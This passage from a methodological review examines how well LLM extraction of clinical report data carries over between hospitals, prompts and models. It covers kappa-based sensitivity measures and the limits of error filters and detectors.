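| Brain scans at a memory clinic | Rotterdam, Dutch | 948 | 22 | Llama 4 Maverick, prompt graph | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Soft-tissue tumours | Leeds, English | 300 | 9 | Mistral Small 24B, few-shot | 0.76 | 0.73 |
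| Soft-tissue tumours | Rotterdam, Dutch | 327 | 9 | DeepSeek R1, prompt graph | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Melanoma | Rotterdam, Dutch | 1,252 | 15 | Mistral Small 24B, one example | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Sarcoma | Masaryk, Czech | 80 | 7 | DeepSeek R1, prompt graph | 0.76 | 0.78 |

A model can score above human agreement and still make more errors than the annotators, because the researchers compared the models with the final agreed labels but compared the annotators with each other. For example, two annotators who each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90 percent of the time, and make their mistakes independently, would agree on only 82 percent of reports. A model that is right 85 percent of the time would exceed that figure while making 50 percent more errors than either annotator.

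The scores are also slightly inflated because the researchers chose the best of 90 combinations of model and prompt for each task using the same reports they used to calculate the scores. This matters most for the Czech task because it has only 80 reports.

### Size, prompting and task definition

With each model's best prompt, the large models averaged 0.78 across tasks, the medium and small models both averaged 0.77, and the tiny models averaged 0.57. A hospital that can run only a 24-billion-parameter model may therefore lose very little performance, but size still matters below a certain point. The medical models averaged 0.73, no better than general models of similar size.

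Because the confidence intervals for the models' averages overlap widely, Spaanderman and colleagues conclude that no model had a significant advantage. Llama 4 Maverick averaged 0.81 (0.72 to 0.90) and DeepSeek R1 averaged 0.78 (0.69 to 0.86). These intervals are wide largely because some tasks are harder than others, so one model could score three points higher than another on every task and their intervals would still overlap. Since all the models were tested on the same reports, comparing them task by task would be a more sensitive test.

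Prompt graphs ranked first in 37 of the 105 pairings of model and task, few-shot prompts in 28, and prompts without examples in only 6. Where a prompt graph ranked first, it improved on the prompt without examples by 12.7 percent on average. Using prompt graphs for everything would probably bring a smaller gain, because that average seems to leave out the pairings where another strategy did better. Prompt graphs also took about 38 seconds per report, compared with 4.5 for few-shot prompts.

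The researchers estimated how much of the variation in scores came from the choice of model and how much from the prompting strategy. The model explained 18 to 37 percent. The prompting strategy explained 31 percent on liver tumours and 35 percent on brain scans, but less than 2 percent on the other tasks. Between 45 and 80 percent remained unexplained. Each task had only one average score for each combination of model and prompt, so much of the unexplained variation probably reflects prompts that suited some models better than others.

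This analysis cannot show that the task matters more than the model or prompt, because the researchers ran it separately for each task. The evidence for that claim is that the best scores ranged from 0.70 to 0.95 across tasks, a much wider gap than the one between large and small models. Some of that range comes from the scoring, because six of the 13 liver tumour fields used the lenient similarity score and the Czech task had no such fields. Without those six fields, the liver tumour score would fall from 0.95 to 0.92.

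Spaanderman and colleagues advise teams to write clear instructions, define the answer options well and review the labels carefully before testing many models. They base this on experience and never compared a careful definition with a vague one. For liver tumours, they used early labels to write the prompt, found gaps and ambiguities, and then revised the labels as well. This probably made the task clearer, but it may also have raised the score by bringing the labels closer to the prompt.

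One melanoma field shows why the advice is sensible. The model had to determine whether a report revised an earlier one. The annotators appear to have answered only "yes" or "no", but the worked example in the published prompt gives "Not specified" for a report with no sign of revision. Any model that followed the example would lose points, whatever its size. The top-ranked combination scored 0.30 on this field, while answering "no" every time would have scored 0.50 if the labels were only "yes" and "no". A second hospital that used the same prompt would have the same problem.

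### The one task that ran at two hospitals

Only the soft-tissue task tested whether performance carries over from one hospital to another. Because the other five tasks each ran at a single hospital, their good scores show that many models can do many tasks, but not that a score from one hospital predicts the score at another.

For soft-tissue tumours, Leeds and Rotterdam used the same instructions and fields, with examples in the local language. The published results for the top-ranked combinations differ by six points overall, but by much more on individual fields.

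| Field | Leeds | Rotterdam | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether it is a soft-tissue tumour | 0.93 | 0.58 | −0.35 |
| Tumour grade | 0.83 | 0.61 | −0.22 |
| Benign or malignant | 0.88 | 0.72 | −0.16 |
| Reason for the request | 0.58 | 0.48 | −0.10 |
| Tumour location | 0.92 | 0.90 | −0.02 |
| Suspected or confirmed | 0.66 | 0.67 | +0.01 |
| Disease type | 0.90 | 0.94 | +0.04 |
| Other possible diagnoses | 0.79 | 0.85 | +0.06 |
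| Type of specimen | 0.38 | 0.53 | +0.15 |

The average absolute difference per field is 12 points, twice the difference in the total. Agreement between annotators also fell on some of the same fields. Agreement on whether the specimen was a soft-tissue tumour was 0.71 in Leeds and 0.52 in Rotterdam, so the Dutch reports or labels may have been less clear. On tumour grade, however, annotators agreed almost equally well at both hospitals (0.73 and 0.72), while the model's score fell by 22 points.

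Three of the steadier fields (location, disease type and other possible diagnoses) used the similarity score, which makes large errors look small. In the researchers' own examples, "bladder" and "head-and-neck" score 0.77, and "evidence of tumour" and "no evidence of tumour" score 0.96. If every correct location scored 1 and every wrong one 0.77, an average of 0.92 would mean only 65 percent were right. The real share is probably higher, since correct answers in different words also score below 1. Spaanderman and colleagues recommend fixed options for fields where negation matters.

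The two columns also differ in model and prompting strategy, since Leeds' results come from Mistral Small with three examples and Rotterdam's from DeepSeek R1 with a prompt graph. A cleaner test would compare Mistral Small's scores at both hospitals using the same strategy. The supplement plots all 90 combinations for both hospitals, but the paper does not calculate how well one hospital's scores predict the other's. Rotterdam's top-ranked combination scored only 0.70, so the combination that won in Leeds with 0.76 would probably have scored lower in Rotterdam.

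### A Mayo Clinic prompt at two other hospitals

*Cross-Institutional Evaluation of Large Language Models for Radiology Diagnosis Extraction* (2025) comes closer to a direct test. According to Ridley, in *LLMs perform well for annotating radiology reports*, researchers developed a prompt at the Mayo Clinic and sent it in a script to all six participating US institutions. Each institution collected 500 reports, 100 for each of five questions, such as whether a chest X-ray report described pneumonia. Local investigators supplied the correct answers. Mayo compared eight models and found Llama 3.1 70B the most accurate. Two other centres then obtained comparable results with it.

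An earlier conference abstract, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Multi-Institutional Radiology Report Annotation* (Moassefi, Folio and colleagues, 2025), reports the accuracy for each finding at Mayo, Massachusetts General Hospital and the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The headings in its table don't line up with the numbers, so the letters A to E stand in for the five findings.

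| Llama 3.1 70B | Mayo | Massachusetts General | UCSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding A | 96% | 82% | 78% |
| Finding B | 95% | 89% | 80% |
| Finding C | 93% | 99% | 99% |
| Finding D | 95% | 99% | 99% |
| Finding E | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| Average | 93.6% | 93.2% | 91.0% |

The averages support the claim that the result carried over between hospitals. With 500 reports per hospital, each average has a margin of error of about two points, so the true accuracies could be equal. This is good evidence that results for simple questions with a short list of possible answers carry over, at least between large US academic hospitals.

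The pattern of errors transferred less well. With 100 reports per finding, the model made about 32 errors at Mayo, 9 of them on findings A and B. At UCSF it made about 45, 42 of them on A and B. A UCSF team that used Mayo's results to decide which answers to double-check would have started with finding E, where the model's error rate at UCSF was 1 percent. Klenske, reporting on the study for the Radiological Society of North America, writes that accuracy was higher on better-structured reports and that ambiguous wording made pneumonia harder to identify. Either could explain part of the difference.

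Massachusetts General also tried a configuration labelled "simple", probably a simpler prompt. The average fell slightly, from 93.2 to 91.2 percent, but accuracy rose from 82 to 97 percent on finding A and fell from 97 to 66 percent on finding E.

The abstract's other results are less consistent. Mayo has two rows for what looks like the same model, with averages of 93.6 and 90.4 percent, a larger gap than the one between Mayo and UCSF. A smaller Llama variant scored 95 percent at Mayo, which conflicts with the statement that Llama 3.1 70B was the most accurate there. Emory University got only 65.7 percent with the older Llama 3 70B, and either the model or the hospital could explain the low score. The scoring rule may also have contributed, because Moassefi and colleagues counted long explanations as wrong even though most of them contained the right answer.

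### Model and human errors on 185 fields

Totals can also hide how errors are spread across fields and reports within a single clinic. In *Who Fails Where?*, Li, Deslandes and colleagues (2026) ran three local models on 49 ultrasound reports from a Canadian clinic. The reports described endometriosis, a disease in which tissue similar to the lining of the womb grows outside it. The models had to fill in 185 fields per report, and a research assistant did the same by hand.

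| | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation between reports | Wrong fields per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 20B | 86.0% | 6.9 points | 26 |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.5% | 4.6 points | 36 |
| Mistral 7B | 78.9% | 4.7 points | 39 |
| Research assistant | 98.4% | 2.1 points | 3 |

The assistant rarely misunderstood a report. Its typical mistake was to extract a nodule's three dimensions correctly but not split them across the three fields that the database required. For gpt-oss, accuracy was 97.3 percent on dates and 92.7 percent on numbers, but 80.0 percent on free text and 77.3 percent on fields with fixed options. It tended to leave out values, mishandle negation or choose the wrong standard term. A script can detect an unsplit measurement but not a wrong "yes", which has the same format as a correct one.

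Li and colleagues give this breakdown only for gpt-oss. Llama and Mistral had nearly equal totals, but they may have failed on quite different fields. The breakdown also doesn't match the overall score of 86 percent, because fixed-option fields make up 157 of the 185 and the four accuracies would therefore give a total of about 78 percent. The ranking of the field types by accuracy is therefore more reliable than the exact figures.

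Although gpt-oss was the most accurate model on average, it scored below 65 percent on a few reports. Some had unusual formatting, which led to a series of errors, and others contained many negated or conditional findings. Suppose gpt-oss scored 87.5 percent on ordinary reports and 60 percent on unusual ones, while Llama scored 80.5 percent on both. If 5 percent of reports were unusual, gpt-oss would average about 86 percent, well above Llama. At a clinic where more than about a quarter were unusual, Llama would have the higher average.

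The total also depends on how much the reports leave out, because a correctly empty field counts as correct. For example, a model that gets 95 percent of the empty fields and 65 percent of the filled ones right would have an accuracy of 86 percent if 70 percent of the fields were empty. At a clinic with more detailed reports, where only 40 percent were empty, its accuracy would be 77 percent.

When the researchers told gpt-oss which seven fields were the most important clinically, mean accuracy rose from 87.0 to 88.8 percent, a small gain compared with the variation between reports. They take this as a sign that the errors come from the model's limits and not from gaps in the instructions. However, the new prompt only stressed that these fields mattered, without explaining how to treat a phrase such as "no definite nodule" or which standard term to use for "mass". Definitions and examples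 might have helped more, as examples often did for Spaanderman and colleagues.

People can also misjudge where the errors are. In interviews for the companion paper *EndoExtract*, Li, Deslandes and colleagues (2026) found that two research assistants trusted numbers and doubted fields that required interpretation. The team therefore built a review screen that requires people to check five interpretive fields and treats more than 150 others as trustworthy numerical data. But the field list in *Who Fails Where?* has only six numeric fields. If the two systems share that list, most of the fields that skip mandatory review are fixed-option fields, the type on which gpt-oss was least accurate.

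## Prompts moved from one model to another

Teams often write a prompt for one model and keep it when they switch to another. In the London study, a prompt format that worked well at one hospital also worked well at a second, but the base model stayed the same. McMurry, Phelan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Symptom Identification From Clinical Text*, ran one set of prompts on four models and found that no single prompt worked best for all four.

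The models searched emergency notes on patients with COVID-19 for 11 symptoms of respiratory infection, such as cough and loss of smell. The shortest of the five prompts only told the model to act as a chart reviewer, someone who reads records and labels them. A second prompt added basic labelling rules. A third added to those rules a list of what to include for each symptom, a fourth instead added a list of what to exclude, and the longest combined everything. An exclusion rule might tell the model not to record shortness of breath just because a note advises the patient to use an inhaler if breathing becomes difficult.

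The researchers paired each prompt with four methods of turning the output into a table, which gave 20 strategies per model. They used 103 notes from Boston Children's Hospital to choose each model's best strategy, then scored it on 202 others.

| Model | Best prompt | F1, Boston | F1, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | Role only | 81.7% | – |
| Mixtral 8×7B | Role, basic rules, exclusions | 83.5% | – |
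| GPT-3.5 | Role only | 90.0% | – |
| GPT-4 | Role, basic rules, inclusions | 91.4% | 94.0% |

A hospital that wrote its prompt on GPT-4 and then switched to Llama 2 for privacy would have kept a list of criteria that Llama 2 did better without. It is more certain that the list hurt Llama 2's performance than by how much. When a team picks the best of 20 strategies on 103 notes, chance can easily decide between two with similar scores.

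The last column comes from 308 notes from 21 emergency departments in Indiana. GPT-4's F1 was 2.6 points higher there than in Boston with the same prompt, although the Indiana patients were of all ages and Boston's were 21 or younger. The F1 of a method based on diagnosis codes fell from 45.1 percent in Boston to 26.9 percent in Indiana, so staff at the two sources coded symptoms differently. This is good evidence that GPT-4's prompt also worked at new sites. But McMurry and colleagues ran only GPT-4 in Indiana, so their study doesn't show whether the results for Llama 2 and Mixtral, the two open-weight models, would also hold there.

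### A prompt developed on Llama and run on gpt-oss

A team in Arizona developed a prompt on one open-weight model, Llama 3.3 70B, and then ran it on another, gpt-oss-120B (Bai, Cui and Finkelstein, 2026, *Extracting Cardiorespiratory Symptoms From Clinical Notes Using Open-Weight Large Language Models*). The models had to list heart and lung symptoms and give each a diagnosis code.

The team refined the prompt on 93 notes from MTSamples, a public collection of sample medical transcripts. Many of the changes responded to Llama's mistakes. For example, Llama had inferred a cough from "congested respirations", so the team told it to extract only symptoms the note stated outright. Llama also treated blood pressure readings as symptoms, so the team told it to ignore examination findings with numbers in them. Finally, the team split the work between two prompts, one to find symptoms and one to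 assign codes, and added a filter. These changes raised Llama's F1 for symptoms on the 93 notes from 0.54 to 0.90.

The test used 500 other notes from the same collection, of which only 69 mentioned a heart or lung symptom.

| | Llama 3.3 70B | gpt-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, symptoms | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Recall, symptoms | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| F1, symptoms | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| F1, codes | 0.69 | 0.87 |
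| Notes with an invented symptom | 26 | 4 |
| Notes with a finding from another body system | 10 | 7 |
| Notes with a missed symptom | 14 | 12 |

gpt-oss did better than Llama, the model for which the team had written the prompt, and nearly all of the improvement was in precision. The notes contained about 92 heart and lung symptoms. The published scores imply that each model found about 80 of them, but Llama added about 46 wrong ones and gpt-oss about 10. A reviewer who had learned from Llama's output to look mainly for invented symptoms would need a different routine for gpt-oss, whose most common error was missing a symptom.

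Llama's own drop in precision shows that the development notes mattered too. Its average precision was 0.89 on the 69 notes with a symptom, so most of its wrong symptoms probably came from the 431 notes that had none. The team had chosen the 93 development notes because they described symptoms, so the team had little chance to notice the problem. Averaging the scores note by note would also have hidden it, because that method gives a perfect score for a correctly blank answer. The two models score 0.95 and 0.97 that way.

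Bai and colleagues conclude that their method generalises well across models. gpt-oss scored well with the refined prompt, but their results do not show that the prompt was the reason, because they never ran gpt-oss with the plain instructions that gave Llama 0.54. If gpt-oss would have scored 0.85 with those instructions, it did not need the refinement, and almost none of the benefit carried over.

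### How much of the improvement carries over

To separate the prompt's contribution from the model's ability, a study has to run three prompts on the new model: a plain one, the one tuned on the old model, and one tuned on the new model. Then:

gain carried over = score with the old model's prompt − score with the plain prompt

gain available = score with the new model's own prompt − score with the plain prompt

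The medical studies do not report all three scores, but *No Loss, No Gain* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports them for five general reasoning tasks. Its method, GRACE, has one language model repeatedly rewrite a prompt for another. GRACE gives the rewriting model some questions that the other model answered correctly using the prompt and some that it answered incorrectly, and keeps the new version only if it scores higher on separate questions. After five rejections in a row, it shortens the prompt and replaces narrow instructions with general ones.

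The researchers tuned prompts on DeepSeek-V3, where the average score rose from 77.5 to 94.1 percent. They then used the same prompts unchanged on Llama 3.3 70B, where the score rose from 77.9 to 85.2 percent, and on GPT-4.1. They also tuned separate prompts on GPT-4.1, so the transferred prompts can be compared with prompts tuned for that model.

| Task, run on GPT-4.1 | Plain prompt | Tuned on DeepSeek-V3 | Tuned on GPT-4.1 |
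|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a shape from drawing code | 43.0% | 52.0% | 94.5% |
| Classifying translation errors | 72.9% | 80.7% | 85.0% |
| Spotting sarcasm | 93.7% | 93.7% | 95.8% |
| Recommending films | 75.0% | 92.1% | 97.1% |
| Reasoning about beliefs | 87.0% | 82.5% | 96.5% |
| Average | 74.3% | 80.2% | 93.8% |

On average, the moved prompts raised accuracy from 74.3 to 80.2 percent, which is about 30 percent of the 19.5 points available. The share varied by task, from 77 percent for films to 17 percent for shapes, and on beliefs the moved prompt got 18 fewer answers right out of 400 than the plain one. A team that measured only the average rise could reasonably call the move a success without knowing that retuning could add another 13.6 points. The true gap between moved and retuned prompts may be slightly smaller, because Shi and colleagues report the best test result among their final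 prompts, which inflates the scores of prompts on the model they were tuned for.

Moved prompts can also do harm more often than this. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, moved prompts between many pairs of models, both proprietary and open-weight. The task was to solve chess puzzles from a text description of the board and a list of legal moves. Starting from a one-sentence instruction, six automatic methods searched for better prompts for eight models. The researchers took the best prompt from each of seven models and ran it on the other seven. (For the eighth model, GPT-5.6 Luna, no method had found a prompt worth keeping, so it only received prompts from others.)

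Of the 49 moves, 31 raised the new model's accuracy above its score with the plain instruction, 16 (about a third) lowered it and two made no difference. Many of the changes were small. With 559 test puzzles, one extra solved puzzle adds 0.18 percentage points.

A prompt's gain on the model it was tuned on poorly predicted how well it would work on other models. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite benefited most from tuning, with its average accuracy rising from 26.3 to 33.9 percent under the best method, but its prompt made five of the seven other models worse. The only prompt that helped all seven other models was tuned on Jev 1.13, a much weaker model that solved under 10 percent of the puzzles even after tuning. That prompt raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 14.5 to 17.6 percent, a larger gain than any method achieved by tuning on DeepSeek itself.

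This may be because Jev picks from the list of legal moves and cannot return an illegal or badly formatted one, so its prompt had no such mistakes to correct and could be entirely about chess. Flash Lite's best prompts, by contrast, were about 78 percent worked examples, which may have suited how that model learns from examples. This explanation is still a guess, because there were only seven source models.

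### Instructions for the task and corrections for one model

Some parts of a prompt give the model information it could not otherwise have, such as the invented registry's rule that recent quitters count as current smokers. Every model needs that rule, and it is likely to help any model that can follow it. Other parts were added to correct a mistake that one model kept making. They help another model only if it makes the same mistake, and they can make an already careful model overcorrect.

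Suppose a team adds the sentence "Do not report a symptom unless you are certain" to the prompt and runs both models on the same notes.

| | Old model, before | Old model, after | New model, before | New model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented symptoms | 20 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Missed symptoms | 5 | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total errors | 25 | 13 | 16 | 21 |

The sentence nearly halves the old model's errors but adds five to the new model's, because the new model invented little and was already leaving out too much. In a real case from the drug-use study, a warning against assuming one behaviour from another helped Qwen far more than Med42.

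Many instructions both correct a model's habit and define the task accurately. Bai's team did both when it told Llama to extract only what the note stated. Such an instruction is fairly safe to keep when the prompt moves to another model. If gpt-oss never infers a cough from congested breathing, the instruction does little harm.

*APO-DD* (Takada, Okatsu and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing the distinction directly. The task was to sort the messages in a busy group chat into separate conversations. The researchers divided the prompt into task instructions, which explain how to decide where a message belongs, and chat formatting, which controls how the messages are laid out. They used an automatic method to tune each part for Qwen3.5-9B on four versions of the task, then moved the tuned parts to Gemma-4-12B.

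On Gemma, the tuned instructions beat the starting prompt in three of the four versions; in the fourth, tuning had left the instructions unchanged. The tuned formatting had helped Qwen in all four versions, but on Gemma it mostly did worse than the starting prompt. The best formatting also gave Qwen its highest scores on two other chat collections, one of them from a different platform, so its benefit carried over to new text but mostly not to a new model, even on the same text. Similarly, a hospital network's prompt could work well at every site and then do worse when the network replaces the model.

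The experiment covered only one pair of models, and the researchers ran the tuning once for each setting. They also did not fully separate the instructions from the formatting, since some task advice ended up in the formatting. Although the tuned instructions transferred better, they did not consistently improve on the starting prompt on Qwen, the model they were tuned on.

GRACE's results fit the same explanation. Shi and colleagues also moved prompts produced by PromptAgent, a method that learns from errors but has no step for generalizing a prompt. Those prompts gained 12.0 points on DeepSeek-V3, but only 2.1 on Llama and 2.4 on GPT-4.1. GRACE's prompts gained 16.7 points on DeepSeek-V3, 7.2 on Llama and 5.9 on GPT-4.1, so they kept about twice the share of their original gain. The two methods differ in other ways too, so the generalizing step may not be the whole reason.

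Shortening a prompt to the minimum that works for one model can also make it specific to that model. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) started with a 1,749-character worked example that showed models how to turn programming requests into logical expressions. A script deleted pieces of the example and kept each deletion only if the model's output on two test cases stayed the same. It did this separately for six open-weight models with 8 to 72 billion parameters and removed an average of 65 percent of the text.

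The researchers then gave each shortened example to the other five models. At temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from the output, 22 of the 30 moves produced usable output, with an average accuracy of 78.1 percent, or 57 percent if the eight failures count as zero. At temperature 0.5, 28 moves worked, with an average of 75.1 percent, or 70 percent with the failures included. The lower temperature therefore has the higher average only when failures are excluded.

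The most heavily cut examples transferred worst to other models. At temperature 0, the example cut for Qwen 2.5 32B kept about 63 tokens and worked on none of the other models. The one for Llama 3.3 70B kept about 29 and averaged roughly half the right answers on the others, while the one for Gemma 2 9B kept about 90 and averaged 96.7 percent. In the second run, the Qwen 2.5 32B example kept about 97 tokens and averaged 93.4 percent. The deleted text was redundant only for the model the script was testing, which could fill the gaps with its default behavior. A hospital that trims a prompt to save computing time should therefore keep the full version for its next model. With two test cases, however, the percentages are weak evidence about other tasks.

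Models can also rely on different parts of the same document, which affects whether a correction will be useful. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models yes-or-no questions about short passages. They measured how strongly each model leaned towards "yes", and how much this changed when they deleted one sentence or word at a time. They compared the models using r², which is 1 when two models' values have a perfect linear relationship and 0 when they have none. For a typical pair of models, r² was 0.72 for the answers, 0.45 for the effects of deleting a sentence and 0.17 for the effects of deleting a word.

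Part of that gap arises because any two competent models will lean towards "yes" when the answer is yes, which raises their agreement on answers. When Chlenski and colleagues looked only at questions with the same correct answer, the gap between agreement on answers and agreement on sentence effects almost disappeared. Their closer comparison of Qwen 2.5 14B and GPT-4o is more useful here. Where a single sentence strongly supported the answer, the two models relied most on the same sentence 82 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent expected by chance. On the remaining questions, they did so only 47 percent of the time.

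For extraction, this suggests that two models will usually take a dose from the same line if the note states it plainly, but may use different lines to decide whether a patient is frail. An instruction to ignore a misleading line would then help only the model that was relying on that line.

### Three prompts and two models on the same discharge summaries

None of these experiments compares the effect of a new prompt with that of a new model on the same hospital notes. Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, made that comparison on discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, a newer MIMIC collection. The study used three prompts that asked for the same fields. One described the task in prose, another told the model to quote its evidence before answering, and the third was a questionnaire. Murin ran all three on GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 nano at temperature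 0.

In one field, the models chose the main reason for admission from 47 categories. The table gives the share of notes on which this choice changed.

| Change | Notes with a different main category |
|---|---|
| New prompt, larger model | 11–12% |
| New prompt, smaller model | 26–32% |
| New model, same prompt | 46–48% |

Switching models changed the main category on nearly half of the notes. With the larger model, switching prompts changed it on about one in eight, and Murin uses that figure in the summary to conclude that the model matters several times as much as the prompt. With the smaller model, switching prompts changed it on more than a quarter, so the model mattered only about one and a half to two times as much.

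The prompts were also more alike than prompts from three independent teams would be. The questionnaire's results at first differed systematically from those of the other two prompts, so an automatic procedure rewrote it before the main comparison, cutting the targeted disagreements from 547 to 75. Murin made no similar effort to bring the two models' results closer together. The comparison therefore probably understates the effect the prompt would have in practice.

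Many of the tags that changed between models probably moved from a vague category to a specific one. Catch-all categories, such as "other", made up 44 percent of the smaller model's tags and 26 percent of the larger model's, while the share for planned procedures unrelated to cancer rose from 3.5 to 8.9 percent. A hospital that changed models halfway through a year could therefore report that planned admissions had more than doubled, even if its mix of patients had stayed the same.

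Both models are proprietary and come from the same company, so this study cannot show whether moving prompts between two families of open-weight models would change more answers or fewer.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Simple percent agreement works less well for the study's 17 yes-or-no fields, such as whether the patient had a palliative care consultation, because most summaries do not mention such things. If two prompts each produced "not documented" for a random 95 percent of notes and "yes" for the rest, their outputs would match on about 90 percent of notes by chance.

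Cohen's kappa allows for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two prompts are each used to extract the same field from 100 notes, with "no" for an explicit denial and "not documented" for no mention.

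| | Prompt B: yes | Prompt B: no | Prompt B: not documented | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A: yes | 20 | 0 | 4 | 24 |
| Prompt A: no | 0 | 22 | 12 | 34 |
| Prompt A: not documented | 4 | 6 | 32 | 42 |
| Total | 24 | 28 | 48 | 100 |

The two prompts produce the same answer for 20 + 22 + 32 = 74 notes. Multiplying the two prompts' shares for each answer and adding the results gives an expected agreement of 0.24 × 0.24 + 0.34 × 0.28 + 0.42 × 0.48 = 0.35. Kappa is (0.74 − 0.35) ÷ (1 − 0.35) = 0.60.

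Kappa between prompts measures how much the answers depend on the wording, not how accurate they are, because both prompts can lead a model to the same wrong answer. If a model always mistook a mother's stroke for the patient's, every prompt might return "yes" for those notes and kappa could still be perfect. Murin could not measure accuracy because there were no human labels for the notes.

If each note has only one right main category, at least one model is wrong whenever the two disagree. They disagreed on at least 45.7 percent of notes, so their average error rate on that field must be at least about 23 percent. The comparison cannot show how the errors are divided between them. The true rate could be lower if some notes have more than one reasonable category, as might a note for a patient admitted with both pneumonia and heart failure.

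### "No" and "not documented"

In the invented table, 18 of the 26 disagreements are between "no" and "not documented". Merging those two answers into "not yes" leaves eight disagreements and raises kappa from 0.60 to 0.78.

Murin did the same with the real answers. On 6,500 notes, merging the two options cut disagreements between prompts by 69 percent, from 24,523 to 7,688. Direct conflicts between "yes" and "no" had made up only 2 percent of the original disagreements. The table gives the median kappa across fields.

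| Comparison | Three options | "No" and "not documented" merged |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts, smaller model | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Different prompts, larger model | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Different models, same prompt | 0.32–0.43 | 0.68–0.70 |

Merging categories always removes some disagreements, so the fall in the raw count is weak evidence by itself. But kappa, which corrects for the higher chance agreement that comes with fewer categories, also rose. The prompts mostly gave the same answer on whether a finding was present, but differed on whether an absent finding had been denied or just not mentioned.

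For example, suppose a summary lists consultations only with cardiology and nephrology. One prompt may lead the model to answer "no" for palliative care because the list looks complete, while another may lead it to answer "not documented" because nobody wrote that the palliative care team had not come. People face the same choice when they label records. The "Not specified" example in the melanoma prompt probably caused errors for the same reason.

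The merged scores also change the comparison between the two models. With three options, the larger model's prompts agreed no better than the smaller model's, but with two options they agreed clearly better. On acute kidney injury, for example, the larger model's kappa was 40 points lower than the smaller model's before merging and 6 points higher afterwards. Murin attributes such reversals partly to the smaller model's confusion between "no" and "not documented". But merging must have helped the larger model more, which suggests that the larger model confused the two more often. The larger model seems to have been better at detecting items that were present, but more sensitive to the prompt's wording when they were absent.

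Even with the options merged, the two models agreed with each other less (0.68 to 0.70) than different prompts did on either model. Changing the model therefore also changes some answers about whether a finding is present, so these answers still need checking after the options are merged.

Whether to merge "no" and "not documented" depends on what the data are for. A registry that counts patients with kidney injury can merge them, but an audit of whether staff asked about falls must keep them separate because it measures the difference between them. Murin suggests a separate field for that, so the model would be asked first whether the note discusses the subject and then what is written about it. The study did not test such a field or a prompt that offered only two options, which might give different answers from merging three.

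Other fields varied in how much they depended on the wording. With the smaller model, pairs of prompts gave the same answer on 95 to 97 percent of notes for mental status and for how independent the patient was at discharge. They agreed on 70 to 84 percent of notes for whether the patient's condition was improved, stable or unchanged. Some yes-or-no fields, including orders not to resuscitate, complications acquired in hospital and documented fall risk, remained unreliable even with the larger model and merged options. A wrong answer about resuscitation could be serious, so that field needs checking against the notes whichever prompt or model a hospital uses.

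## Filters and error detectors moved to another model or site

Teams usually add filters to catch errors that remain after they have improved the prompt. They often design a filter after reading one model's mistakes on one hospital's notes, so it can be as hard to transfer to another model or hospital as a prompt is.

### What each kind of filter can detect

Suppose a model makes four errors on the invented diabetes note. It gives the metformin dose as 850 mg instead of 500 mg, adds ramipril (a drug the note never mentions), records the mother's stroke as the patient's, and leaves the next visit blank.

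| Filter | Wrong dose | Added drug | Mother's stroke | Blank next visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility rule | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Match to source text | Catches | Catches | Misses | Misses |
| Second model as checker | Can catch | Can catch | Can catch | Often misses |
| Agreement among models | Only if another model differs | Only if another model differs | Only if another model differs | Only if another model differs |
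| Trained detector | May catch | May catch | May catch | Usually misses |

A plausibility rule, like the unit and schedule checks at the opioid clinics, uses only the extracted values. Metformin tablets come in 850 mg, so the wrong dose passes. A rule could require an entry for the next visit, but it couldn't check whether the note included one.

Source matching searches the note for the value the model extracted. It accepts "stroke" as the patient's diagnosis even when the note says only that the patient's mother had one, because the word appears in the note. It can also reject a correct value that the model has reworded, such as "2" for "twice daily". A looser version uses an entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another.

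A trained detector is a small classifier that scores each word or answer for signs of error. Its input may be the model's internal activity or the probabilities the model assigned to each word. It can detect signs of guessing, but it has little to score when the model leaves something out.

Researchers usually report such scores as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct item. Chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) measured how well single checks find unsupported words in text that models wrote from supplied documents. Checking whether each word appeared in the source scored 0.597, and the best entailment check scored 0.641. Matching words against the source probably works better on extracted fields than on ordinary prose, which contains many harmless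 words that are not in the source.

### The same filter after two different models

Suppose a filter catches 90 percent of unsupported values and no omissions. Two models make 100 errors each and return 1,000 correct values each.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported values | 80 | 20 |
| Omissions | 20 | 80 |
| Errors before the filter | 100 | 100 |
| Errors after the filter | 28 | 82 |
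| Errors if the filter also deletes 5% of correct values | 78 | 132 |

The filter removes 72 of model A's errors and 18 of model B's. A team that validated the filter on model A and then switched to model B would be left with almost three times as many errors as it expected, although the two models looked equally accurate before filtering.

Real filters also delete some correct values, and each deletion creates an omission. In this example, the filter does more harm than good if it deletes more than 7.2 percent of model A's correct values or more than 1.8 percent of model B's. Sending suspect values to a reviewer avoids these omissions but takes staff time.

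Such a filter can also change which model is worth using. In the Arizona symptom study, Llama made about 58 errors, 46 of them invented symptoms, and gpt-oss made about 22, 10 of them invented. A filter that caught 90 percent of the invented symptoms would leave about 17 errors for Llama and 13 for gpt-oss, closing most of the gap.

### Another model's text and another model's internal activity

Two studies seem to have conflicting results on whether trained detectors work on a new model. Both studies' detectors use hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token.

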